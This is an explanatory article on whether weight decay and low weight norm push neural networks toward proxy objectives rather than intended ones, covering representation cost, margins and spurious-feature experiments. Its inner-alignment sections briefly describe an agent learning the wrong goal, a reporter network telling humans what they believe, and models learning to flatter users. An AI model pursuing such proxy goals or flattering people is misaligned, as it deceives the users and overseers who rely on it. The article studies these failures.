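# Whether intended objectives have lower weight norm than proxy objectives

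## Weight decay and the choice between functions that fit the same data

Weight decay is a standard technique for training neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and image recognisers. At every step of training, it slightly shrinks the network's weights, the numbers inside it, which favours networks that can do their job with small weights. Engineers mostly use it because it helps models cope with examples that were not in the training data. It also matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what their designers want. Training data seldom settle how a model will behave everywhere, and often both the wanted behaviour and some unwanted substitute fit the data. If the two need weights of different sizes, weight decay favours the one that needs smaller weights, even if that is the unwanted one.

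### Weights, loss and decay

A neural network multiplies its input by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through simple nonlinear functions, and repeats this over many layers. Designers choose the architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections), and training sets the weights, usually starting from random values. The training loss measures the network's errors on a set of examples, and an optimiser adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. In the basic method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the optimiser computes each adjustment from a small random batch of examples, and a number called the learning rate controls the size of the adjustment.

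The weight norm is the sum of the squares of the weights. (Mathematicians would call this the squared L2 norm.) A network with just two weights, 3 and 4, has a weight norm of 25. Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay*, a textbook chapter, introduces weight decay as a penalty on this quantity, so that training minimises

L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where w stands for the weights, L(w) for the training loss, ‖w‖² for the weight norm and λ for the strength of the penalty. Under SGD, with learning rate η, each step then becomes

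w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η ∂L/∂w.

The last term is the ordinary step that lowers the loss, and the factor (1 − ηλ) is the decay. With λ at 0.1 and a learning rate η of 0.0003, the decay shrinks every weight by 0.003 percent per step. Over 100,000 steps, a weight that does nothing to lower the loss would shrink by about 95 percent.

The textbook's example has two thermometers side by side. One model gives both readings a weight of 1, and another gives them weights of 501 and −499. When the readings agree, the two models produce the same output. If the first thermometer reads a tenth of a degree too high, the first model's output shifts by 0.1 and the second's by about 50. Their squared weight norms are 2 and 500,002, so even a very small λ strongly favours the first model.

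Weight decay has the most influence over choices that the data leave open. For a linear model, Dive into Deep Learning shows that if the training inputs vary by an amount μ along some direction, weight decay of strength λ keeps a fraction μ/(μ + λ) of the weight that the data alone would give that direction. The fraction is close to 1 where the inputs vary a lot, so the data largely determine the weight, and it falls to zero where the inputs do not vary at all.

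The units of the inputs also affect the weight norm. Re-expressing one input in millimetres instead of metres divides its weight by 1,000 and its contribution to the weight norm by a million, without changing any prediction. A function's representation cost, the smallest weight norm that can produce it, is therefore defined only for a particular architecture and way of presenting the inputs.

Developers commonly train language models with AdamW, whose weight decay is only approximately a penalty on the weight norm. AdamW is a variant of Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step according to the size of its past gradients (the slopes of the loss). If the loss includes a norm penalty, Adam rescales the penalty's gradient too, so weights with large gradients shrink less. AdamW applies the shrinking separately, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, and every weight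 loses the same fraction per step. Weight decay and a norm penalty are equivalent under plain SGD, but not under Adam. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) describes a weight decay coefficient of λ = 0.1 as "a kind of default" for pretraining language models.

### Cows on grass, camels on sand

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give a thought experiment that many later papers reuse. Someone trains a network to tell cows from camels, using photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The network does well in training but fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it learned to classify green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels.

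Consider a simple example in which every training cow is on grass and every training camel is on sand. The network receives only two numbers: the first is +1 for a cow's shape and −1 for a camel's, and the second is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Shape is the core feature, the part of the input that the designer wants the network to use. Background is a spurious feature, which just happens to match the label in training. The network multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results, and a positive total means "cow".

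One more condition is necessary, because otherwise the network could keep all its answers and make its weights as tiny as it liked. For a given example, the margin is how far the output lies on the correct side of zero. Require a margin of at least 1 on every training example, and at least three rules qualify:

| Rule | Weights (shape, background) | Weight norm | Output for a cow on grass | Output for a cow on sand |
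|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 1, 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Background only | 0, 1 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Half of each | ½, ½ | ½ | +1 | 0 |

All three rules give the same answers on the training pictures but differ on the cow on the beach, and nothing in the data favours one over another. The half-and-half rule has the lowest weight norm, so minimising the norm selects it, even though it gives no answer either way for that picture.

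If the training set also contains some cows on sand and camels on grass, a rule based on background gets these exceptions wrong, and the network must fit them separately. The half-and-half rule no longer fits all the data, and the lowest-norm rule that does uses only shape. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, point out that this is true in the simplified setting however rare the exceptions are. On real images, which are messier, they find that trained classifiers often rely on the spurious feature even when the training set contains exceptions.

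Data that leave several answers open are an example of underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) apply the term to any training procedure that could return many different predictors with equally good scores on new examples from the same source. They tested production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. Changing an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights, did not change the systems' ordinary scores but did change their performance on tests designed to examine unusual conditions.

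### Intended objectives, proxies and inner alignment

The intended objective is what the designer wants the trained model to pursue, which here is naming the animal. The intended function is the input-output behaviour that would carry out this objective on all relevant inputs, not only those in training. A proxy is a different function that also fits the training data but departs from the intended one elsewhere, or the objective behind such a function. "Call green landscapes cows" and the half-and-half rule are both proxies. Some papers use the word differently. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026), for instance, uses it for the training objective itself, the measurable stand-in for what the designer wants.

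That other usage belongs to the separate problem of a designer rewarding the wrong thing, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls goal misspecification. Inner alignment concerns whether the trained model pursues the objective that its training rewarded or some other objective that happened to earn the same reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that a model can end up with the wrong goal even when the designer has specified the right one perfectly.

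In the usual example, researchers trained a video-game agent to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level anyway. The reward had been correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "go to the end of the level" had earned identical scores in training, as the two rules for cows had. Something other than the reward must have determined which one the agent learned, and weight decay is one candidate.

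### When the proxy fits better

In these examples, the intended function and the proxy fit the training data equally well, so weight norm decides between them. Faulty labels can make the proxy fit better. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) illustrates this with a thought experiment from the Alignment Research Center. One network guards a diamond. A second network, the reporter, answers questions about what the first has detected, and a human marks its answers right or wrong. The reporter could faithfully translate the first network's information, or it could work out what the human would believe and say that. Both strategies fit the data equally well if the human never makes a mistake, but after a single mistake the second fits better because it reproduces the mistake.

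The intended function can still have a lower penalised loss than the proxy, but only if λ/2 times the reduction in weight norm is larger than the loss it adds. Suppose that λ = 0.1 and that the faulty labels add 0.02 to the intended function's loss. Its weight norm must then be more than 0.4 below the proxy's, so a slightly lower norm is no longer enough.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, think that a network's preference for simple functions may correct some errors in its training labels. They point to experiments in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of the weaker model's errors. They expect this preference to help less with systematic errors. If human raters regularly reward flattery, for example, "agree with the user" is a simple rule that greatly reduces loss, so a preference for simplicity would not steer the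 network away from it.

A proxy can also fit better when every label is right. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The doctors may have known things the image did not show. The most accurate predictor on this data has to use the ink, which will be absent in a clinic where the network is used before a doctor has examined the patient.

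The opposite trade is also possible, where a proxy that fits somewhat worse is favoured because it is simpler. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) derive this in *You Are What You Eat* from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics with its own measure of model complexity, distinct from weight norm. With n training examples, the theory favours the simpler, less accurate solution as long as n/log n is below the gap in complexity divided by the gap in loss, so more data eventually reverses the preference. Their result applies to an idealised Bayesian learner. They hypothesise that it extends to ordinary training, and cite supporting evidence from small transformers (the type of network behind language models).

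### The argument in five premises

One line of reasoning concludes that weight decay pushes training toward proxies, and so toward models with the wrong goals. It has five premises.

1. **Several functions fit the training data.** The intended function is among them, along with at least one proxy.

2. **Training with weight decay ends near the cheapest of these functions.** The cheapest is the one that the minimum-norm solution computes, meaning the setting of the weights that fits the data with the smallest weight norm. For linear classifiers a related result holds even without weight decay. Under some conditions, as Nagarajan and colleagues recount, gradient descent given unlimited time converges to the max-margin classifier, the one that reaches a margin of 1 on every example with the least norm.

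3. **Proxies are usually simpler than the intended function.** *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, states that models often adopt a simpler proxy goal that correlates with the training reward. *Patterning* (2026) gives the case of an agent rewarded for reaching cheese that is often, though not always, in a corner: "go to the corner" may be a simpler policy than "go to the cheese". According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), a bias toward simplicity was also the main explanation that earlier researchers proposed for results of this sort. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add a reason to expect it of human values in particular, which involve many contingent rules and edge cases that a heuristic can skip. Reverse this premise and the argument becomes a hopeful one. Developers might expect, as Harris and colleagues put the thought, that the intended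 behaviour is itself the most economical fit to the feedback.

4. **Simpler functions need less weight norm.** "Simple" in the third premise may refer to a short description, to few effective parameters or to some other measure, whereas weight decay acts only on the size of the weights. This premise connects the two.

5. **The function that a network learns shows which goal it learned.** A function is a mapping from inputs to outputs, and a goal is what a system's behaviour is directed at. When the agent ran past the coin to the end of the level, researchers took its behaviour as evidence that it had learned the goal of getting there. The fifth premise makes the same step in general, from a ranking of functions by weight norm to a conclusion about goals.

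## Representation cost: the smallest weight norm that produces a function

Weight decay acts on weights, but the question is about functions, and many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. To compare two functions by weight norm, one has to find the cheapest setting for each. Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, defines the representation cost of a function f as

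R(f; Ω) = the minimum of ‖W‖² over all weights W for which f_W(x) = f(x) at every x in Ω.

Here W stands for all the network's weights, f_W for the function they compute, and Ω for a set of inputs. If no setting of the weights computes f on Ω, the cost is infinite.

Penalising the weight norm amounts to penalising R. The training loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs, so the minimisation splits into two stages: find the cheapest weights for each function, then choose among the functions. As long as Ω includes the training inputs,

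min over W of [L(f_W) + (λ/2)‖W‖²] = min over f of [L(f) + (λ/2)R(f; Ω)].

The right-hand side contains no weights. If training found this minimum, R would fully describe how weight decay affects the choice of function.

R depends on the number of layers, the type of nonlinearity and whether the norm includes the biases (constants that a network adds to its sums), and less on width. Jacot, Hongler and colleagues (2022) prove in *Feature Learning in L_2-regularized DNNs* that, for a common family of fully connected networks fitted to N examples, widening the hidden layers beyond N(N + 1) neurons does not lower the minimum any further. On images of handwritten digits, far fewer neurons were enough.

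### One ReLU unit

The most common nonlinear function in such networks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A single unit computes

f(x) = a · max(0, w·x),

where w is the list of input weights and a is the output weight. Multiply w by any positive number γ and divide a by γ, and the function stays the same. The weight norm does not. It becomes a²/γ² + γ²‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of w. This sum is smallest when its two terms are equal, at γ² = |a|/‖w‖, and its value there is 2|a|‖w‖.

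Suppose a = 8 and w has length 2. The weight norm is 64 + 4 = 68. Doubling w and halving a gives 16 + 16 = 32, which is 2 × 8 × 2, the lowest possible. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (Ongie and Parhi, 2026) does the same calculation for a whole layer of units. The cost of a function is the smallest sum of 2|a|‖w‖ over any collection of units that produces it. The paper counts half the sum of squares, so its formula has |a|‖w‖ without the 2.

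Because of this rebalancing, doubling a unit's output doubles its representation cost, whereas doubling the output of a linear model quadruples it. Splitting one unit into two identical units with half the output each leaves the total unchanged. Spreading the weight over several inputs of the same unit still reduces it, since the length of (½, ½) is about 0.71 and the length of (1, 0) is 1.

### The same function on the training data

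Whether the intended function and the proxy have different representation costs depends on Ω. If Ω contains only the training pictures, the three rules for telling cows from camels are the same function. Its representation cost is ½, because weights of ½ and ½ have the smallest norm of any that produce those outputs. If Ω also contains cows on sand and camels on grass, the rules are three different functions, and only the half-and-half blend still has a representation cost of ½.

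For any architecture, a proxy that produces exactly the intended outputs on the training inputs has, by definition, the same representation cost on those inputs as the intended function. Their costs can differ only when Ω includes inputs outside the training set, for instance when it contains every input the model might receive in use.

Jacot and colleagues define the representation cost both for a whole function and for a list of outputs on the training inputs, and the penalised loss involves only the latter. Any weights that fit the training data also compute outputs on all other inputs, so the cost on the training inputs equals the lowest cost of any extension of the data, meaning a function over all inputs that agrees with the data. Weight decay favours the lowest-cost extension, which may be neither the intended function nor the proxy that the designer had in mind, as in the cow example,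 where it is the blend.

Ongie and Parhi describe a known result for networks with one input and a single hidden layer of ReLU units. If the norm leaves out biases and a straight-line term, the cost of a function is proportional to the total change in the slope of its graph. In the units used here, the cost is twice that change. Suppose such a network sets the dose of a drug from body weight, and every patient in the training data weighs between 50 and 80 kilograms and receives 1 milligram per kilogram. The doctors intend the dose to stay at 80 milligrams for anyone heavier than 80 kilograms.

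| Rule above 80 kg | Change in slope | Weight norm | Dose at 130 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose stays at 80 mg (intended) | 1 | 2 | 80 mg |
| Dose falls by ½ mg per kg (a proxy) | 1½ | 3 | 55 mg |
| Dose keeps rising by 1 mg per kg | 0 | 0 | 130 mg |

In the second row, the intended function needs a smaller weight norm than the proxy, but this doesn't matter because the straight line needs a smaller norm than either. The cap on the dose increases the required weight norm without improving the fit to the training data.

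Sometimes more than one extension of the training data has the lowest weight norm. For example, if the training outputs are 2, 1, 1 and 2 at the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2, they fit both a V-shaped graph with its point at zero and a graph with a flat bottom between −1 and 1. At zero, the V-shaped graph has an output of 0 and the flat-bottomed graph has an output of 1. Both have a total slope change of 2, so the weight norm is no reason to prefer either.

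### Minimum norm and maximum margin

To fit the data, a classifier usually only needs outputs with the correct sign, not particular values. Two classifiers that give the same answers can therefore have different representation costs, even on the training inputs, because their outputs can differ in size. The max-margin classifier has the smallest weight norm of any classifier with a margin of at least 1 on every training example. It gets its name because, up to rescaling, it also has the largest minimum margin of any classifier with weight norm 1.

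Maximising the margin at a fixed weight norm and minimising the norm at a fixed margin give the same classifier up to scale. If a linear classifier with a weight norm of 1 has a smallest margin of m, dividing its weights by m brings the smallest margin to 1 and the norm to 1/m². A larger m gives a smaller norm, so the classifier that maximises the margin also minimises the norm. In the cow example, the blend has weights of about 0.71 and 0.71 when scaled to a norm of 1. Its margin is then √2, or about 1.41, so dividing the weights by the margin gives a norm of ½. Shape alone has a margin of 1 and therefore a norm of 1.

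The same argument applies to a ReLU network with L layers and no biases. Multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by c^L. If weights with squared norm 1 give a smallest margin of m, rescaling them to give a smallest margin of 1 changes their squared norm to m^(−2/L). So again, the larger the margin at norm 1, the smaller the norm needed to reach margin 1.

Classifiers are usually trained to minimise cross-entropy, which penalises assigning low probability to the right answer, rather than to meet an explicit margin requirement. With two classes, an example with a large margin m adds about e^(−m) to the loss. This never reaches zero, so once a network classifies every example correctly, larger weights always lower the loss further, and without weight decay the weights keep growing. Weight decay stops this growth at a finite size. When λ is small, that size is large, and the examples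 with the smallest margins account for nearly all of the remaining loss, since an example with a margin of 5 adds about 150 times as much as one with a margin of 10. So among weights of equal norm, those with the largest minimum margin have the lowest loss.

Jacot notes that R also describes the bias of networks trained on cross-entropy without weight decay, which agrees with the result for linear classifiers under the second premise. However, gradient descent can take a very long time to reach the solution this bias favors.

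### What the theory covers

For networks with one hidden layer, Ongie and Parhi (2026) recover an exact formula for the representation cost of any function, and a minimum-cost fit to N examples needs at most N active neurons. For deeper ReLU networks, they prove that a minimum-cost fit exists and that hidden layers of N² neurons are wide enough to compute it, which settles an earlier open problem. There is still no explicit description of the cost for networks with more than two layers of weights.

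In the cow example, averaging the shape rule and the background rule gave a rule with half the representation cost of either. With one hidden layer, the average of two functions never has a higher representation cost than both of them. Ongie and Parhi prove that this guarantee fails for ReLU networks with more than two layers, at least two inputs and at least two outputs. In these networks, some pairs of functions that each have a representation cost of 1 have an average with a representation cost above 1. Their inequalities limit the average's representation cost to about 1.41 for a four-layer network. A deep network may therefore need a lower weight norm to represent one rule than a mix of two, but the theorem doesn't imply that this rule is the intended one.

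Depth can also make the function that fits the training data with the lowest weight norm differ from the function that generated the data. Jacot shows that in very deep networks, the lowest-norm fit may depend on fewer independent directions than the true function.

These theorems concern fully connected networks, whereas language models are transformers. They also describe the minimum of the penalised loss regardless of the algorithm used to look for it, but the second premise of the argument further requires that training end up near that minimum.

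### Where training actually ends

Language model training typically uses most of the data only once before it stops. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 for 50,000 steps, with a learning rate that peaked at 0.0006 and then fell to a tenth of that. With weight decay of λ = 0.1, those settings shrink a weight that doesn't affect the loss to about a fifth of its starting size. Removing such weights is the easiest part of reaching the minimum-norm solution, and even that would be unfinished at the end of the run.

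Their experiments on images are a more direct test. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with the same weight decay and three different learning rates, and later lowered the learning rate to the same small value in every run. All three networks finished with the same training loss and weight norm, and therefore the same penalised loss, but their error rates on new images differed. Either the networks had not reached the minimum penalised loss, or several functions shared that minimum. In both cases, the penalised loss did not determine which function the network learned.

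D'Angelo and colleagues attribute the difference to noise. Small batches make SGD's steps partly random, and this randomness fades as the loss approaches zero. Weight decay keeps the loss from reaching zero, so the noise persists. They conjecture that the noise steers the network toward functions whose outputs change little when the weights change slightly. In support, they find that the error rate depends mostly on the product of the learning rate and λ, with the best results on one image dataset at a product of about 0.005. If they are right, weight decay influences which function the network learns by favouring functions that tolerate noise, and these need not have the smallest norm.

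#### Normalisation

Modern networks also contain normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them to a standard size. If a normalisation layer directly follows a set of weights, multiplying those weights by 10 or by 0.001 leaves the network's function unchanged, so they can shrink toward zero whatever the function is. If this were true of every weight in a network, the network could produce each of its functions with a norm arbitrarily close to zero, and R could not rank them.

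Only some of a transformer's weights can be rescaled without changing the function. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts where weight size still affects the function, which include the layers that read in and write out the text, the adjustable scaling factors inside normalisation layers, and the connections that carry a signal past a layer unchanged.

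Even where the size of the weights doesn't affect the function, it affects training. A step of length 0.01 turns weights of length 1 by about 1 percent of their length, but weights of length 10 by only 0.1 percent. Training therefore depends on the effective learning rate, which for optimisers like Adam is the learning rate divided by the length of the weights. Weight decay keeps this ratio high by keeping the weights short.

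Liu and colleagues tested whether the training loss depends on anything besides this ratio. They trained one language model with λ = 0.1 and another with no weight decay, adjusting the second model's learning rate at every step so that the two ratios matched. The loss curves differed by 0.005 on average, less than the 0.011 to 0.016 difference caused by changing only the random seed in a comparable setup. In 26 further comparisons, on models with 100 million to 1 billion weights, they matched the ratio while imposing different weight sizes and learning rates, and every gap was below 0.005. They do not yet know why the match is so close. Making the network less sensitive to the size of its weights made the match worse, so normalisation alone cannot explain it.

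D'Angelo and colleagues had found the same on their smaller GPT-2, except that runs without weight decay broke down partway through in the low-precision arithmetic that developers use to save time and memory. They also found that their language models did about as well on new text as on training text even without weight decay, so a norm penalty had little overfitting to correct.

These results count against the idea that weight decay searches for the function that needs the smallest weight norm, but they concern loss on ordinary text. Two models with identical loss curves could still produce different outputs on unusual inputs, as the three image classifiers did on new images.

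#### AdamW

AdamW adds a further complication because it applies weight decay separately from the gradient step. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) analyses the simplified case where every step uses all the training data. It shows that if AdamW converges, then under mild conditions it converges to a point that satisfies the standard conditions for minimising the ordinary loss while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay coefficient (between −10 and 10 for λ = 0.1). This constraint limits the largest absolute weight rather than the sum of squared weights.

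This can change which function training favors. Take a linear classifier with two inputs that both match the label, one with values of +2 and −2 and the other with values of +1 and −1. A penalty on the weight norm gives the stronger input twice the weight of the weaker one. Under Xie and Li's constraint, both weights go to the limit of 10, because raising the second weight that far lowers the loss without adding any penalty. AdamW would then rely more on the weaker input than a ranking by R predicts. Real training runs use small batches and stop before they settle, so the theorem does not establish where a language model ends up, but it does remove the main reason to expect the minimum-norm solution.

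#### How much weight decay changes in a language model

Weight decay has a small effect on loss. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) tests six decay settings on a model with 130 million weights. Loss on held-out text was 3.112 with no decay and 3.096 at the best setting, λ = 0.2, an improvement of about half a percent. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that strong weight decay speeds up short runs and that the advantage fades in longer ones.

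Pretraining loss doesn't capture all the effects of weight decay, however. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* studied models of up to 4 billion weights during pretraining and fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a specific task. For one model with a billion weights, λ = 0.6 gave the best pretraining loss, but λ = 1.0 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Some models with higher pretraining loss performed better after fine-tuning. Stronger decay also made the models' internal representations easier to separate with a linear classifier.

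The paper cites work by Kobayashi and colleagues in which weight decay lowered the rank of attention layers, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. Attention multiplies some pairs of weight matrices directly, and a low representation cost favours low rank for a product of two matrices. So in this part of a real language model, weight decay moves the weights in the direction R predicts, even if training stops well short of the minimum.

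## Strong signals: why a proxy that is easy to read off needs less weight

In the cow example, shape and background were equally strong, since each was an input of +1 or −1. Real features differ in strength. Grass may fill most of a photograph while the cow's outline takes up a small part. A stronger input needs a smaller weight to produce the same output, so a proxy that shows up strongly in the input can require a smaller weight norm than a faint core feature.

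### Two features of unequal strength

Let the label y be +1 or −1. The core feature equals y and the spurious feature equals B times y, where B is its strength. A linear classifier with weights w₁ and w₂ has a margin of at least 1 on every training example if

w₁ + Bw₂ ≥ 1.

Using the core feature alone takes w₁ = 1, for a weight norm of 1. Using the spurious feature alone takes w₂ = 1/B, for a weight norm of 1/B². The cheapest classifier uses both, in proportion to their strengths:

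(w₁, w₂) = (1, B)/(1 + B²), with weight norm 1/(1 + B²).

For B = 3, the three rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Weights (core, spurious) | Weight norm | Margin if the spurious feature flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core only | 1, 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Spurious only | 0, ⅓ | 0.11 | −1 |
| Cheapest blend | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.8 |

At B = 3, the proxy supplies 90 percent of the blend's margin. If it flips at test time, the core feature contributes 0.1 and the proxy −0.9, so the classifier gets the example wrong. In general, the margin after a flip is (1 − B²)/(1 + B²), which is negative whenever B is above 1. With B = ⅓, the margin would be +0.8, and the same pressure toward small weights would favour the intended answer. AdamW's limit on the largest weight, described above, would make the two weights equal, but the proxy would still supply 75 percent of the margin at B = 3.

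Repeating a feature across several inputs increases its total strength. Suppose the core feature appears in 16 separate inputs, each equal to y. Their squared strengths add up to 16, against 9 for a proxy with B = 3. The classifier with the smallest weight norm then takes only 36 percent of its margin from the proxy, and if the proxy flips, the margin is still +0.28. A core feature repeated across many inputs can therefore need less weight norm than a single strong proxy.

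As with the cows on sand, a single exception gives the core-only rule the lowest norm. If one training example has a core feature of y and a spurious feature of −By, the classifier must also satisfy w₁ − Bw₂ ≥ 1, so any weight on the proxy requires a larger w₁. The lowest-norm weights are then w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, however large B is. For B = 3, their squared norm is ten times that of the blend.

This reversal depends on fitting the exception at full margin, which weight decay does not require. Suppose the loss on each example is the amount by which its margin falls short of 1, averaged over n examples, and λ = 0.1. Moving from the blend to the core-only rule raises the penalty by 0.045. Keeping the blend leaves the exception's margin 1.8 short of 1, which adds 1.8/n to the average loss. With more than 40 examples, the blend therefore has the lower penalised loss, even though it gets the exception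 wrong.

### Four points and slow convergence

Nagarajan and colleagues study the same two features in a dataset with four distinct points, one for each combination of label and spurious feature value (+B or −B). The spurious feature agrees with the label in a fraction p of the training examples. The max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature as long as p is below 1.

Gradient descent, however, left weight on the spurious feature. In a linear classifier trained on 2,048 such examples with B = 1, the spurious weight's share of the total levelled off well above zero, at a higher value for larger p. At the start of training every example has about the same influence, so the majority pushes the spurious weight up. As the loss falls, the gradients shrink, and the correction takes extremely long. The spurious feature's contribution, relative to the core feature's, provably fades only like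 1/ln t after training time t, so halving it requires squaring the training time.

The proof covers training without weight decay, but decay would not remove the proxy completely. A core-only rule gives every example the same margin. Adding a tiny weight on the proxy therefore helps the majority more than it hurts the exceptions, which lowers the average cross-entropy, and the penalty on such a small weight is negligible. So when p is above one half, the rule with the lowest penalised loss always relies on the proxy to some extent.

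Nagarajan and colleagues isolated the effect of frequency in neural networks. They built a balanced dataset in which every image appeared once with a spurious feature that matched its label and once with one that did not, then duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on the spurious feature, both on handwritten digits and on small photographs. A change in the minimum weight norm could not have caused this, because duplicates add no new constraints and so do not change the smallest norm that fits the data with a given margin.

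A preference for low norm and a tendency to learn strong features faster would both lead a network to favour a strong proxy, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart when the proxy has no exceptions in the training data. In the two-feature example, every training input is a multiple of (1, B), so gradient descent starting from zero moves the weights only along that direction. It ends up with the same blend that minimises the norm, even without weight decay.

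### When the proxy has a simpler shape

A proxy can also need less weight because it requires fewer bends in the function. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, where the label depends on whether two inputs are equal (the XOR function). A third input correlates with the label.

Suppose all three inputs are +1 or −1, the third always matches the label, and the network has no biases. Reading the label from the third input takes two units, one for each sign. By the formula for a balanced unit, 2|a|‖w‖, each adds 2 to the squared weight norm, for a total of 4. Computing the label as the XOR of the first two inputs takes four units, one for each combination of their signs. The unit for "both positive" has input weights (1, 1), of length 1.41, and an output weight of ½, so it adds 1.41 once balanced.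 The four together add about 5.66.

Every network that reaches a margin of 1 on these data has a weight norm of at least 4. In the linear case, blending the two features lowered the norm because they could share a unit. Here the two rules need different units, so blending them doesn't lower the norm, and the network with the smallest norm ignores the core feature entirely. A network that uses only the proxy has a smaller norm than one that uses only XOR until the proxy's strength falls below about 0.71. The paper's theorem is about what SGD learns, not the norm, but it is consistent with this result. It shows that the spurious feature inevitably dominates when the spurious correlation is as strong as possible.

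Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known experiments of this kind in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They counted a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes with it. In a "linear" feature, positive examples lie on one side of zero and negative examples on the other. In a "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate in five bands along one input.

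We can use their dimensions and the slope formula for one-input networks to compare the squared weight norms the two features need. Neighbouring classes are 0.2 apart, so going from an output of −1 to +1 takes a slope of 10. The linear feature needs one ReLU unit with that slope, which has a squared weight norm of 20. The 5-slab feature needs slopes of 10, −10, 10 and −10, a total change of 60, so its squared weight norm is at least 120.

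Shah and colleagues found that networks behave as this comparison predicts. They trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on data with 50 features, one linear and the rest 5-slabs, any one of which was enough to determine the label. They then shuffled features between test examples and measured how well the outputs still separated the classes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell to about 0.5 when they shuffled the linear feature but stayed at 1 when they shuffled all the slabs. Networks trained without the linear feature reached 100 percent accuracy using the slabs, so the slabs were not too hard to learn.

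They repeated the test on images that joined a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset to a photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image classifiers scored 1.00 after the photographs were shuffled, but between 0.50 and 0.52 after the digits were shuffled. GoogLeNet, one of the four, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 percent accuracy when it had only the photographs.

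These observations show only which solution training favors, since Shah and colleagues did not compare the weight norms of the rival solutions. They also prove that, on a simplified dataset with one linear and one 3-slab feature, SGD learns to use only the linear one, and they describe this as a sacrifice of margin. Their margin is the distance in input space from an example to the decision boundary, which differs from the output margin at a fixed weight norm. If the noise inputs are left out, the linear-only network needs the least weight norm for a given output margin on their data, because tilting a unit toward the slab raises its output on some positive examples but lowers the average over all of them.

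#### Is the preference universal?

*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) later trained networks on similar collages of MNIST and CIFAR images. Networks with ReLU units relied mostly on the digits, but two learned activation functions shifted the preference toward different parts of the image. The paper concludes that simplicity bias is not an inevitable effect of SGD, although with enough training steps the networks still came to rely mainly on simple features. An explanation based on weight norm would also predict that the preference depends on the activation function, because the activation function affects how much weight norm is needed to represent each function, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

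*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits Shah and colleagues' task. It treats a network's top-ranked components as its most important features, and finds that networks generally do pick up information from the photographs. This finding and Shah and colleagues' could both be right if a network can represent a feature without using it in its final answer.

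*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) lists several ways researchers have measured simplicity: projections of the input onto a few dimensions, the straightness of decision boundaries, and gaps in accuracy between spurious and reliable features. It also proposes a measure based on frequency, but does not list weight norm as a measure.

### Choosing among equally predictive cues

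Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, compared colour, scale, shape and orientation as cues. They trained networks on images of simple objects on a black background, in which the four cues varied together so that any one of them gave the right label. At test time they varied the cues independently. With three classes, a network that relies entirely on colour scores 100 percent if the labels follow colour and 33 percent if they follow any other cue.

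Fully connected networks and vision transformers showed almost exactly that pattern. ResNet20, a convolutional network, was less extreme. It also relied most on colour, followed by scale, shape and orientation. On photographs of faces, the networks relied more on ethnicity than gender, and more on gender than age. The order was much the same across architectures and ten random starts.

To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn each cue with a training error below 1 percent. Colour took about 1,200 weights, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. These counts match the order of preference, but they don't measure weight norm, which can be very large even in a model with few weights, such as the thermometer model with only two.

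They also measured how far they could move a network's weights away from a solution before retraining led to a different cue. They could move the weights furthest from colour solutions. This is a distance between two settings of the weights, whereas the weight norm is a squared distance from zero, so a solution can allow large moves and still have a large norm. The experiment therefore shows which solutions training reaches easily, but not which have a lower norm.

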